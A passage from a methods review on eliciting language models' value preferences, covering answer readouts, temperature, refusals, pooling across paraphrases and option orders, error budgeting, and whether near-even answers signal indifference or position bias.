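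A follow-up from April 2024, *Look at the Text* by Wang, Hu and colleagues, used MMLU exam questions instead, with an instruction to give only a single letter. It found that the advantage of written answers depended on how often the two readouts disagreed:

| Model | Mismatch | Entropy across orders, first token | Entropy across orders, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
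| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed more than 50% of the time, the written answers had less label bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Gemma's written answers were also more accurate, with 50.8% correct compared with 30.2% for its first tokens.

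These models are now very old, and later work is more mixed. Shen and colleagues compared first tokens, sampled text and scores for the full option text on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, with models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. When the prompt's format changed, neither first tokens nor sampled text was consistently steadier. When the options' order or labels changed, sampled text was steadier for the Llama and Qwen models. Scoring the full option text gave the steadiest results overall. The n-th root used in that scoring may account for part of this, since it pulls the options' scores closer together and makes shifts between them look smaller. Larger models were steadier with all three methods.

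Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open-weight models, including versions of Qwen 3 that reason before answering. They asked the models to predict how particular people had answered political surveys, and showed the options with and without letters, in the original order and in reverse. For the largest models, agreement between answers to these four versions was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. It was 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own reply, and 0.74 when a program restricted the model to writing one of the listed options in a fixed format. First-token methods were also more likely to give invalid answers, especially with reasoning models.

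Imitating a voter is a different task from stating a preference, so the ranking of readouts may not carry over to value questions. The fixed format is still practical because it needs no separate classifier and because OpenAI and Anthropic support such formats for their current models.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the first token of a free reply. The study had models write answers starting with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all its probability on one of these tokens, but its answers were correct about as often when they started with the others. If value questions are similar, the first token of a free reply mainly reflects a habit of phrasing. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 opinion survey comparison on the leading models of 2026, and outsiders can't repeat it on models whose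 probabilities aren't available.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that reasons first writes a passage r and then gives its answer. The probability of answer a is therefore an average over all the passages that the model might write:

P(a) = Σ P(r) · p(a | r)

Reading the token probabilities after one passage gives p(a | r), which can be very different from P(a). Suppose the probability of "tell her" is 0.99 after half of the possible passages, which favour candour, and 0.01 after the other half. Each reading makes the model look almost certain, although it chooses each option half the time.

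The researcher has to average over many runs, and using token probabilities then barely reduces the number needed. In this example, the average of the readings from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.049, compared with 0.050 for counting the 100 answers. If the passages left the probability at 0.6 or 0.4 instead, the standard error of the averaged readings would be 0.01. Token probabilities help only to the extent that they are still well away from 0 and 1 when the model finishes reasoning.

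Wang, Zhang and Choi found that judge models spread their probabilities less widely across scores after writing an explanation. On one benchmark, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When the mean score was used, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 scoring tests. Miller recommends using token probabilities only for questions that a model answers without reasoning, and sampling several answers per question otherwise.

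With reasoning switched off, the measurement again takes little compute, but the answers can depend more on option order, as they did for DeepSeek's model in Won and colleagues' study. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons by default, so a survey that turns reasoning off tests the model in a mode that many users never see.

Sampling with reasoning costs more but is affordable for a short survey. Presenting 18 dilemmas with the options in both orders, and sampling 100 replies for each order, takes 3,600 calls. If each reply, including reasoning, takes 500 tokens, the output costs about $72 at Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2.

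### Temperature

How often each option is sampled also depends on the temperature T, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. With two options, the temperature divides the log-odds by T. At T = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At T = 0.7, an option with a probability of 0.73 comes up 81% of the time, and at T = 0 the model always picks the more probable option.

Low temperatures therefore hide minority answers. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 59%.

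Some researchers set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting, and gives two examples with true-or-false questions. In one, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between zero and one. Temperature zero rounds each of them to zero or one, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated sampling can't reduce this variance, because every repeat gives the same answer. In the other, the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and one, and rounding raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

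The bias can be larger on a value survey. A model that favours candour with a probability of 0.55 on each of 20 dilemmas would choose it all 20 times at temperature zero, and so appear completely committed to it. In the painting example, the probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 become one and zero, so averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 instead of 0.55, and the slight lean towards telling her disappears. With a reasoning model, temperature zero also produces only one line of reasoning, so the result doesn't show what answers other lines of reasoning would have reached.

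Temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which a large open-weight model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at that setting, because the result depended on how the server grouped requests. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were the same. Temperature zero is not an option for some current models. OpenAI requires developers to leave out the temperature setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons, and Anthropic tells them to omit it for Claude Fable 5.2.

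### Refusals and unreadable replies

A written reply may choose neither option. The model might refuse, or say that the answer depends on how much money the friend has saved. Scherrer and colleagues dropped such replies, Shen and colleagues split each one equally among the options, and Wang, Ma and colleagues counted refusal as a separate answer.

Suppose a share r of the replies choose neither option, and a share q of the remainder choose "tell her". Dropping the invalid replies gives q. Scoring each of them as one half gives

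q + r · (½ − q)

which pulls the result towards an even split in proportion to the refusals. The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between two models, as in this invented example with 100 replies each:

| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her" | 54 | 80 |
| "Keep quiet" | 6 | 20 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |
| Score if dropped | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Score if counted as one half | 0.74 | 0.80 |

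Dropping the invalid replies makes V look more candid, and scoring them as one half makes W look more candid. Neither rule is right in general. The first assumes that V would have split its 40 missing answers as it split the others, and the second assumes that it would have split them evenly. Depending on how those 40 would have gone, V's score could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. Reporting the three shares separately requires neither assumption, and it is also better if declining to take a side is a defensible response to the dilemma. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check in which five of six free-form replies from GPT-4 were balanced between the two sides.

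Dropping invalid replies can also undo the balancing of option orders. Suppose the painting question gets 100 replies in each order. With "tell her" first, all 100 are valid and 70 are "tell her". In the other order, 80 are refusals and 8 of the 20 valid replies are "tell her". Pooling the valid replies gives 78 out of 120, or 0.65, because most of them come from the first order. Averaging the shares for the two orders, 0.70 and 0.40, gives 0.55, which is the right estimate if the refusals are unrelated to the choice.

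Answers can be missing for technical reasons. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning counts towards the limit on reply length, so a request with a low limit may end before the model writes an answer. The researcher should raise the limit and ask again, rather than count the reply as a refusal or a sign of indifference.

### Short and long replies

The free replies that researchers classify are often only a sentence or two long, whereas people who ask a model for advice may get several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether short and long replies express the same values. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each action is linked to a list of values, such as honesty or privacy. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five open-weight families, before and after training to follow instructions or human preferences.

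In the short replies, the models chose an action. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and used a rating system from online games to estimate the strength of each of 301 values. For the long replies, they asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the most preferred values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier on average ranked higher.

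The rankings from short and long replies correlated only weakly, and the additional training improved the match only modestly. Rankings from replies with five arguments agreed less with those from replies with 10 or 20 than the 10- and 20-argument rankings agreed with each other.

This is weaker evidence of inconsistent values than it may seem, because the two rankings measure different things. A model might put an argument from honesty first because it is the easiest to explain, then choose the kind action. Random variation also lowers the correlation. When Nair and Wang sampled the long replies ten times, one model's rankings (OLMo 7B's) barely agreed with each other, so they could hardly have agreed with the ranking from its short replies. Still, this study provides no evidence that the average of a model's single-letter answers over every option order also describes its longer advice.

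## Pooling answers across paraphrases

The corrections described so far leave the wording of the question alone. If a model answers "What would you do?" differently from "Which would be the better choice?", changing the option order or the readout will not reveal it. To pool answers across paraphrases, an analyst follows seven steps:

1. Write or generate rewordings of the question.
2. Remove any that change what the model has to decide.
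3. Add reversed wordings, in which agreeing counts for the other side.
4. Show each wording with the options in balanced orders, in a new conversation each time.
5. Give each wording a weight before looking at the answers.
6. Combine the orders within each wording, then combine the wordings.
7. Report how much the wordings differ, next to the mean.

Psychologists use interchangeable versions of a test, called parallel forms, in a similar way. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends writing prompt variants as parallel forms and reporting the average and variance across them.

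### Paraphrases for questions with known answers

Researchers first pooled paraphrases to find out which facts a model had learned. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues had BERT, an early Google model, fill in the blank in sentences such as "DirectX is developed by ___". BERT answered Intel, but correctly answered Microsoft when "developed by" was replaced with "created by".

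Some of the rewordings came from back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language (here German) and back. Others came from searching Wikipedia for phrases that link the same pairs of names. With the original hand-written sentences, the model got 31.1% of the facts right. Using the best single wording for each type of fact raised this to 34.1%, and a weighted pool of wordings raised it to 39.6%.

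Jiang and colleagues used correct answers both to rank the wordings by accuracy on a separate set of facts and to fit the weights, which they chose to make the correct answers as probable as possible. Most of the weight usually went to one wording, and adding lower-ranked wordings to a simple average did not always help. They could also treat a wording that produced a wrong answer as a poor way of retrieving something the model knew. But if one wording of a value question produces "tell her" and another produces "keep quiet", nobody can say which wording failed.

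Later work tried to describe the whole spread of results across wordings instead of looking for the best one. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates how a model would score under each of a large set of prompt templates without running them all. In its simplest version, it assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = θ(i) − β(j)

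where θ(i) describes how well the model does with template i, and β(j) how hard question j is. The procedure spreads the calls so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates. It then fits the equation and uses it to fill in the missing results.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running all of them with 100 templates would take about 1.4 million calls. PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across templates with about 28,000 calls, the equivalent of two ordinary runs of the test. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 percentage points. The differences were smaller when averaged over all subjects, and the same model came first with every template tested.

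A value survey could use this equation by replacing "a correct answer" with "the candid option". The simple version would then assume that each template shifts the answers to every dilemma in the same direction and by the same amount, which may be false for values. Short surveys don't need the shortcut, since asking 18 dilemmas in 20 wordings and both orders takes only 720 calls. PromptEval also takes the set of templates as given, and Maia Polo and colleagues list how to choose that set as an open question.

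### Keeping the question the same

In the question about the friend who paints, "Keep quiet" could become "Say nothing", "Keep your opinion to yourself" or "Hide the truth from her". The first two barely change the choice. The third presents silence as deception and the opinion as a fact that the friend doesn't know. A person could consistently keep quiet about an opinion and refuse to hide the truth, so a model that does the same has not contradicted itself.

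Suppose a model picks "tell her" with a probability of 0.55 under each of four neutral wordings and 0.90 under a fifth that contains "hide the truth". The mean over all five is 0.62, which combines the answers to two different questions. Adding a wording loaded the other way, such as "Hurt her feelings" in place of "Tell her what you think", would not reliably fix this, because the two loaded wordings might not shift the probability by equal amounts.

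Two wordings are different questions if a sensible person could choose one option under the first and the other under the second without changing their mind. The people who apply this test shouldn't see the model's answers, because they might drop the wordings that gave odd results and make the model look more stable than it is.

Some generated paraphrases fail the test. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model write ten paraphrases in each of five rounds. The resulting 50 prompts include questions about which name has "a greater intrinsic value", which name the model expects to like more, and which it "would put first". When asked which it would put first, Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first alphabetically.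 With numbers, it chose the lower one. These are reasonable answers to a question about sorting, but they don't measure the model's preferences.

Automatic similarity checks may not catch such problems. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade texts such as dialogues and summaries. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each set of grading instructions, and people reviewed whether the meaning had stayed the same. The paraphrases shared few words but scored 0.93 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Human raters, however, gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task.

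The models' grades still depended heavily on the wording. On a scale where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect, Subasic and colleagues found agreement of 0.89 when the models were given the same prompt repeatedly, but an average of 0.40 across paraphrases. Agreement was generally lower for subjective qualities, such as whether a dialogue is interesting, than for factual correctness. Prompts that were closer in meaning by the automatic measure did not produce more similar grades, so a high similarity score is not evidence that two wordings will get the same answer.

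Results also depend on the kind of rewording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded the instructions for labelling texts in several ways. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3.2 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and results with rearranged clauses differed from those with the other wordings by 8 to 28 points. Using only paraphrases that swap synonyms could therefore make a model look steadier than it is.

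Rewording only one option can itself bias the answer. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording just the wrong options in an easy science test cut the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by about 12% to 13%. Leading models showed a much smaller but still visible effect. For the painting question, rewording both options to a similar degree avoids giving one of them this advantage.

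### Reversed wordings

Pooling cannot remove a habit of agreeing if "yes" always means the same thing. Suppose an analyst asks a model whether it agrees with the statement "I should tell her what I think". The model favours telling her by v = 0.5 in log-odds, but it also has a habit of agreeing that adds a = 1.5 to the log-odds of "yes", whatever the statement:

| Statement | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
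|---|---|---|
| "I should tell her what I think" | v + a = 2 | 0.88 |
| "I should keep quiet" | −v + a = 1 | 0.73 |

The model agrees with both statements. Half the difference between the two log-odds is 0.5, which measures its preference and corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for telling her. Half their sum is 1.5, which measures its tendency to agree. If the analyst had used only paraphrases of the first statement, 20 of them could all have given 0.88, and that consistency would have made the wrong figure look reliable.

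This works only if the two statements cannot both be true. A model can consistently agree that telling her is acceptable and that keeping quiet is acceptable. Adding "not" can also mislead, because someone who thinks both courses are fine will reject both "I should tell her" and "I should not tell her", which looks like a habit of disagreeing.

In a forced choice, the analyst can reverse the question by asking which option the model would reject. Brucks and Toubia did something similar when they asked for the farther set instead of the closer one in half of their prompts. With two options, rejecting one means choosing the other. Pooling answers to both versions cancels a tendency to name the more striking option regardless of the wording, provided that the tendency is equally strong in both.

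Numerical questions allow a stricter version of this check. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models the success rates of two groups in one wording and their failure rates in the other. The models had to estimate the overall success rate in both cases, so any gap between the answers to the two wordings was an error. Few value questions have reversed wordings that can be proved equivalent by arithmetic, so an analyst usually has to rely on human judgment.

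### Fifty wordings for a preference

Blumer and colleagues used their 50 prompts to study choices with no right answer, between two common first names, two invented city names or two numbers. Each set had 200 pairs, shown in both orders under every prompt, so each model made 20,000 comparisons per set. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B.

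Some preferences were strong on average. All five models favoured larger numbers, for example, and four of the five clearly favoured names that start with a vowel. But changing the wording changed the strength of the preferences and sometimes reversed them. Differences between prompts typically accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in outcomes. The share was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 choosing between numbers, and smallest for Gemini 3 Flash choosing between cities. Most of the rest was noise from single draws.

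The wording also changed the effect of option order. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to favour the option shown first when the prompt was phrased as a command ("Please identify your preferred option"). When the prompt had a phrase inserted in the middle ("Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?"), the model seemed to favour the second option, at least for names and cities. The analyst should therefore balance option order within each wording.

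Blumer and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking from best to worst. They measured the smallest share of choices that any ranking would have to contradict. For names, this share was 10% to 28% under single prompts, apart from one outlier that mostly produced alphabetical order. It fell to 7% when they decided each comparison by a vote across the answers to all 50 prompts. However, combining 50 answers instead of using one would have removed some noise even if the wording had stayed the same. The study did not test 50 answers to the same wording, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from varying it.

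Asking the model which number it would put first produced the most consistent choices between numbers. Only 0.2% of them contradicted a single ranking, compared with a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" A researcher who selected the wording by consistency would therefore have chosen a question that was no longer about preference.

### Weighting and combining the wordings

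Generated sets of paraphrases often contain near-duplicates, which together get a large weight in a simple average. Suppose a set has ten near-identical wordings that give "tell her" a probability of 0.70, and two with a different sentence structure that give 0.40 and 0.30. If every wording has equal weight, the mean is 0.64. If the analyst groups similar wordings and gives both groups equal weight, the mean is 0.53. The analyst should report both figures if they differ much.

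Fitting the weights to the answers, as Jiang and colleagues did, requires an answer key. Choosing weights for consistency has the problem we saw with the sorting question. Equal weights within and between groups are a reasonable default when nobody knows how often users would phrase the question each way. An analyst with a sample of users' real questions can base the weights on that sample instead.

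The analyst must also decide whether to average probabilities or log-odds. Jiang and colleagues got better results with logarithms, and they suggest this is because logarithms heavily penalize an answer that is very unlikely under any one wording. That may help with factual questions, but it gives a single bad paraphrase a lot of influence over a value question. If four wordings give "tell her" a probability of 0.60 and a fifth gives it 0.01, averaging the probabilities gives 0.48, while averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.36.

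It therefore makes sense to average the log-odds over the option orders within each wording, but to average the probabilities across wordings.

As with any set of question forms, the analyst should report the lowest and highest values next to the mean. With many wordings, the 5th and 95th percentiles are more useful than the extremes, because the extremes tend to move further apart as the analyst adds wordings.

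### Instructions and option symbols

The instructions for answering and the symbols for the options can matter more than the wording of the question. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied several parts of the prompt at once while testing 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two personality questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. The models played five invented personas and rated statements such as "Is talkative" on a five-point scale.

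For each persona and statement, the researchers wrote or collected five versions each of the persona's description, the instructions, the statement and the set of option symbols. The symbols were 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5. Combining these gave 625 prompts meant to be equivalent. The researchers measured the difference between two prompts as the average number of scale points that probability would have to move to turn one prompt's answer distribution into the other's. On the Big Five Inventory, the average difference ranged from 0.50 points for a Ministral model to 1.05 for the smallest Qwen3.

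In most of the models, changing the instructions or the symbols moved the answers further than rewording the statement or the persona. Exceptions included the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which was unusually sensitive to the wording of the statement. The researchers also compared the combined effect of these four changes with the effect of using a different persona, which was supposed to change the answers. For a substantial share of the statements, the four changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did, even though they should not have mattered. This was true of some statements even for the largest models.

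The comparison depends on how different the versions were. The rewordings of "Is talkative" were mild, such as "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting", and larger rewrites of the statements might have changed the answers more. The instructions came from different published studies. One asked how much a statement applied to the model and told it not to overthink, while another asked how much it agreed with the statement. Some persona descriptions also changed in meaning. A woman who "sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews" in the original has "financial struggles" and feels "economic pressure" in one version.

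The result may not hold for leading models that reason first, because the study tested only small models with reasoning switched off and read their answers from token probabilities. It also did not reverse the order of the scale. Insensitivity to wording was not always a good sign, since Llama-3.2-1B barely reacted to some changes, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process that part of the prompt.

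*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) provides some further evidence that rewording is not the largest source of variation. It used language models to simulate the participants in psychology experiments. Its scores varied by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points across three wordings of a prompt, and by 3.2 to 24.4 points across four ways of setting up the simulated participant. The setup produced the larger variation in all four cases tested, although scores will usually vary more across four settings than across three.

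These results suggest varying the instructions and symbols along with the question wording in a value survey. Testing every combination of 20 wordings, five instructions and five sets of symbols would take 500 prompts, before balancing the option order. A smaller design gives each wording one instruction and one set of symbols, and uses each instruction and each set of symbols with four wordings. Schwager and colleagues propose averaging over all the variants to remove these effects, but they have not tested whether the averaged answers are closer to real people's answers.

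### Dividing a fixed number of calls

With a limited number of calls, an analyst has to choose between more wordings and more repeats of each. Suppose there are W wordings with R repeats each. If the wordings are independent draws from a larger pool, the error variance of the mean is

wording variance / W + repeat variance / (W × R)

The first term is the error from using this particular set of wordings. More repeats don't reduce it, because each repeat uses a wording already in the set. The second term is the noise from sampling individual answers, and it depends only on the total number of calls.

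Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 between wordings and 0.5 between repeats of the same wording. (The largest possible value for a single choice between two options is 0.5.) With 100 calls, the standard error of the mean is:

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

Even a million repeats of one wording would not bring the error below 0.20. For a fixed number of calls, more wordings always help, but somebody has to write and check them. If preparing one wording costs as much as c calls, the best number of repeats is

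R = √c × (standard deviation between repeats / standard deviation between wordings)

With these standard deviations and a cost equal to ten calls, about eight repeats per wording is best. If the analyst can read the answer probabilities directly, the second term disappears, and 20 wordings with one call each give a standard error of 0.045.

This way of planning comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that divides measurement error by its source. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to calculate how many repeats an audit of models' brand recommendations needs. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, where 1 means no measurement error.

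The analyst needs the standard deviations between wordings and between repeats of the same wording, and can estimate both from a small pilot. The standard deviation of the wordings' averages overstates the spread between wordings, because it includes noise from the repeats. If 20 wordings with five repeats each have averages with a standard deviation of 0.30, the variance of those averages is 0.09. With a variance of 0.25 between repeats, the repeats account for 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 of this. The remaining 0.04 is the variance between wordings, which gives a standard deviation of 0.20.

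The pilot needs more than a few wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the variation between wordings from three, but says the estimate is imprecise. If the wordings' averages are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate with three wordings, and from about three-quarters to one and a half times the estimate with 20.

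Option order is easier to correct for than wording. Two options have only two orders, so using both equally often can remove the order effect. Adding wordings shrinks the wording term but never brings it to zero, because another wording is always possible. With 100 calls, an analyst could use 25 wordings in both orders and ask each combination twice, which would give a standard error of 0.06 if the order effect cancels.

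*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) is the source Didenko and colleagues cite for the comparison of repeats and orders. Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare two chatbots' answers to 80 questions. One method took six samples in a single order, and the other also took six, three in each of the two orders.

Going from three samples to six in the same order raised agreement with human verdicts by 2.2 percentage points for GPT-4 and 2.4 for ChatGPT. Splitting the six samples between the two orders helped further, as the formula predicts, but the extra gain was only about one question in 80 for GPT-4 and two and a half for ChatGPT, so the evidence is weak. The study didn't test whether different wordings would have helped more.

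By pooling selectively, Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the robustness of pooling five wordings for about twice the cost of a single prompt, instead of five times. Their judges were grading texts, however, and with value questions, selection that relies on agreement between wordings could give less weight to the dilemmas on which the wordings disagree.

### Several estimates in one reply

Asking a model for several answers at once can save calls. Jhang tested this on questions about quantities and probabilities, with models giving either one estimate or five with a weight for each. In one example, the model had to judge how likely it is that Tomasz, who spends his weekends watching birds, drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked for one estimate, and values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.9%, when asked for five.

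When a model gives five estimates in one reply, it writes each one with the earlier ones in its context, so the estimates are not independent. If their pairwise correlation is 0.9, averaging all five reduces the variance by only 8%, compared with 80% for independent estimates. The same problem arises when five paraphrases are put in one prompt, where the model can also detect that it has already answered the question.

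Jhang found that asking for several estimates improved some models' answers and worsened others'. In one test, the models learned that an event had happened and then had to give its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 10 percentage points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's about four points closer. In another test, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant number. Asking for five estimates made Qwen3-8B much less sensitive to this number and gpt-oss-120b somewhat more sensitive.

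A later experiment tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for them raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a simple mean of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The added error therefore came from the longer request, not from the method of averaging. We can detect it only because these questions had known answers; on a value question, the same change would have looked like a different opinion.

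### Errors that every paraphrase shares

The variance formula assumes that the wordings' errors are independent. If every wording has an error in common, the expected squared error becomes

shared error² + wording variance / W + repeat variance / (W × R)

and the first term stays the same however many wordings and repeats there are. Suppose the shared error is 0.1. With 20 wordings and five repeats, the typical total error is 0.12 instead of 0.07. With 1,000 wordings, it is still 0.10.

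Pooling does not remove an error that all the paraphrases share. For example, every paraphrase of the painting question states that the friend has not asked for an opinion. If the model takes that as a hint to keep quiet, every wording will contain the hint. Paraphrases may also share habits of phrasing when one language model writes them all from a single starting sentence. The spread between wordings does not reveal such shared errors, so the calculated standard error can be very small while the mean is wrong.

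Comparing sets of paraphrases written by different people helps to test for a fixed value. It can also reveal part of the error that paraphrases share, if the writers work separately from a short description of the dilemma. If the averages for two sets differ by much more than their standard errors, the paraphrases in at least one set share an error. Even if the averages match, both sets could share an error that comes from the description or from the forced choice.

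## Interpreting an average near one half

If a model answers A both when A means telling the friend about her paintings and when A means keeping quiet, it has chosen each option once, so averaging over the two orders gives "tell her" 0.5. An entropy calculation can distinguish this model from one that is split about evenly between the two options in each order, but it cannot explain why the model's answer depended on the letter. There are at least three possible explanations.

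The model may be indifferent. It treats the two courses as equally good and answers A because the prompt demands a letter.

A model whose answers average near one half may still have a preference, hidden by a habit of favoring one position. If the model prefers "tell her" by 0.5 in log-odds and the habit adds 4 to whichever option comes first, the probability of "tell her" is 0.989 when it is listed first and 0.029 when it is listed second. The average is 0.509, and an analyst who records only the more probable answer in each order gets exactly 0.5.

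The model may also have no settled answer. This differs from indifference, which is a definite view that the options are equally good. A person who finds two job offers equally good should prefer either one if its salary rises by $1,000. If the model has no settled view of how two options compare, a small improvement to one need not change its answer, and a new wording might produce a firm answer for either side.

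An auditor could fairly describe an indifferent model as balanced between candour and care. That description would be false if the model had a hidden preference, and it would not apply if the model had no settled answer.

### The case for indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that order effects are usually a sign of indifference. They had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", in both orders and usually ten times per prompt. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

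P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Two outcomes with equal means get a probability of 0.5. If the fitted means and variances also predict choices left out of the fit, the model's choices largely follow a single ranking.

Order effects were rarer in larger models, but even the leading models of the time sometimes chose the same letter in both orders. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

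In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It took the money both times when the sum was $10,000 and the car both times when it was $1,000, but at $3,000 it answered A both times. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model has a real preference about such trades, and that it answers A at $3,000 because it has no strong opinion there.

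They fitted utility models with and without averaging over the two orders. Across a wide range of language models, the fits with averaging predicted held-out choices markedly better. They call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way of indicating neutrality.

They added this argument to the paper in response to criticism. In an online discussion, one critic pointed to cases where option order affected a model's answer more than its preferences did. The critic accepted that averaging controlled for this, but thought the effect showed that the preferences were weak at best and that other habits could dominate them. A defender of the paper replied that order is only one more source of variation in utility, which the variance term already covers. The lead author pointed to the new appendix on indifference.

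The defender's reply works only when each option comes first equally often. If x always comes first, a bias towards the first option consistently raises the estimate of x's mean utility, and the variance term cannot account for this consistent error.

### Why averaging improves the fit

We would also expect a better fit after averaging if the order effect were an ordinary bias. In the earlier example with a preference of 1 and a bias of 2, the probabilities of "tell her" were 0.953 and 0.269. A utility model without a position term can predict only one probability for this pair, so it must be wrong by at least 0.34 in one of the orders. After averaging, it only has to match 0.611, so the fit improves even though the language model is not indifferent.

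The table compares a bias that is the same for every pair with a habit that only breaks ties:

| Preference | Constant bias: first / second | Average | Tie-breaking: first / second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.953 / 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.731 / 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.998 / 0.881 | 0.939 | 0.982 / 0.982 | 0.982 |

Averaging removes an order effect whether it comes from a constant bias or from tie-breaking. Mazeika and colleagues compared averaging only with not averaging, so the improvement they found doesn't show which of the two was present. Half the difference in log-odds between the two orders would show this, because it is 2 in every row with a constant bias, while with tie-breaking it falls from 2 to zero as soon as the model has a preference. An analyst could therefore compare averaging with a utility model that includes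 a position term, and check whether that term shrinks as the gap between the options grows.

People also do not always make the same choice when they face the same options twice. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak list several ways to deal with this. A theorist can treat the inconsistent choices as errors, argue that the options were not really the same, or count every inconsistency as indifference. Davidson and Marschak warn that the last approach "would probably make indifference all-pervasive".

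Their own approach builds probabilities into the theory. They call a person "stochastically indifferent" between two options when the person chooses each with a probability of one half. By that definition, a model that always answers A is indifferent once an analyst pools its answers from the two orders. But this only restates the average and gives no reason to think the model values the options equally.

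The warning applies to recent models too. In Won and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly chose the same letter in both orders on all 18 value dilemmas, but on only four when it could reason first. A simpler explanation than indifference is that the model has a position habit, which reasoning weakens. If repeating a letter meant indifference, the model would have been indifferent on all 18 dilemmas without reasoning, yet had preferences on most of them with it. It is also possible that the model had no answer until its reasoning produced one.

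### Near-even answers to census questions

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* gives the clearest example of averages near one half that do not reflect indifference. The study put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024).

Averaged over option orders, the answers of the base models, which had no training to follow instructions, split almost evenly between yes and no, even on whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months. Most people answer no to that question.

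The content of the options probably had little effect on which letter these models chose. Calling the models indifferent makes little sense, because whether someone has given birth is not a matter of preference.

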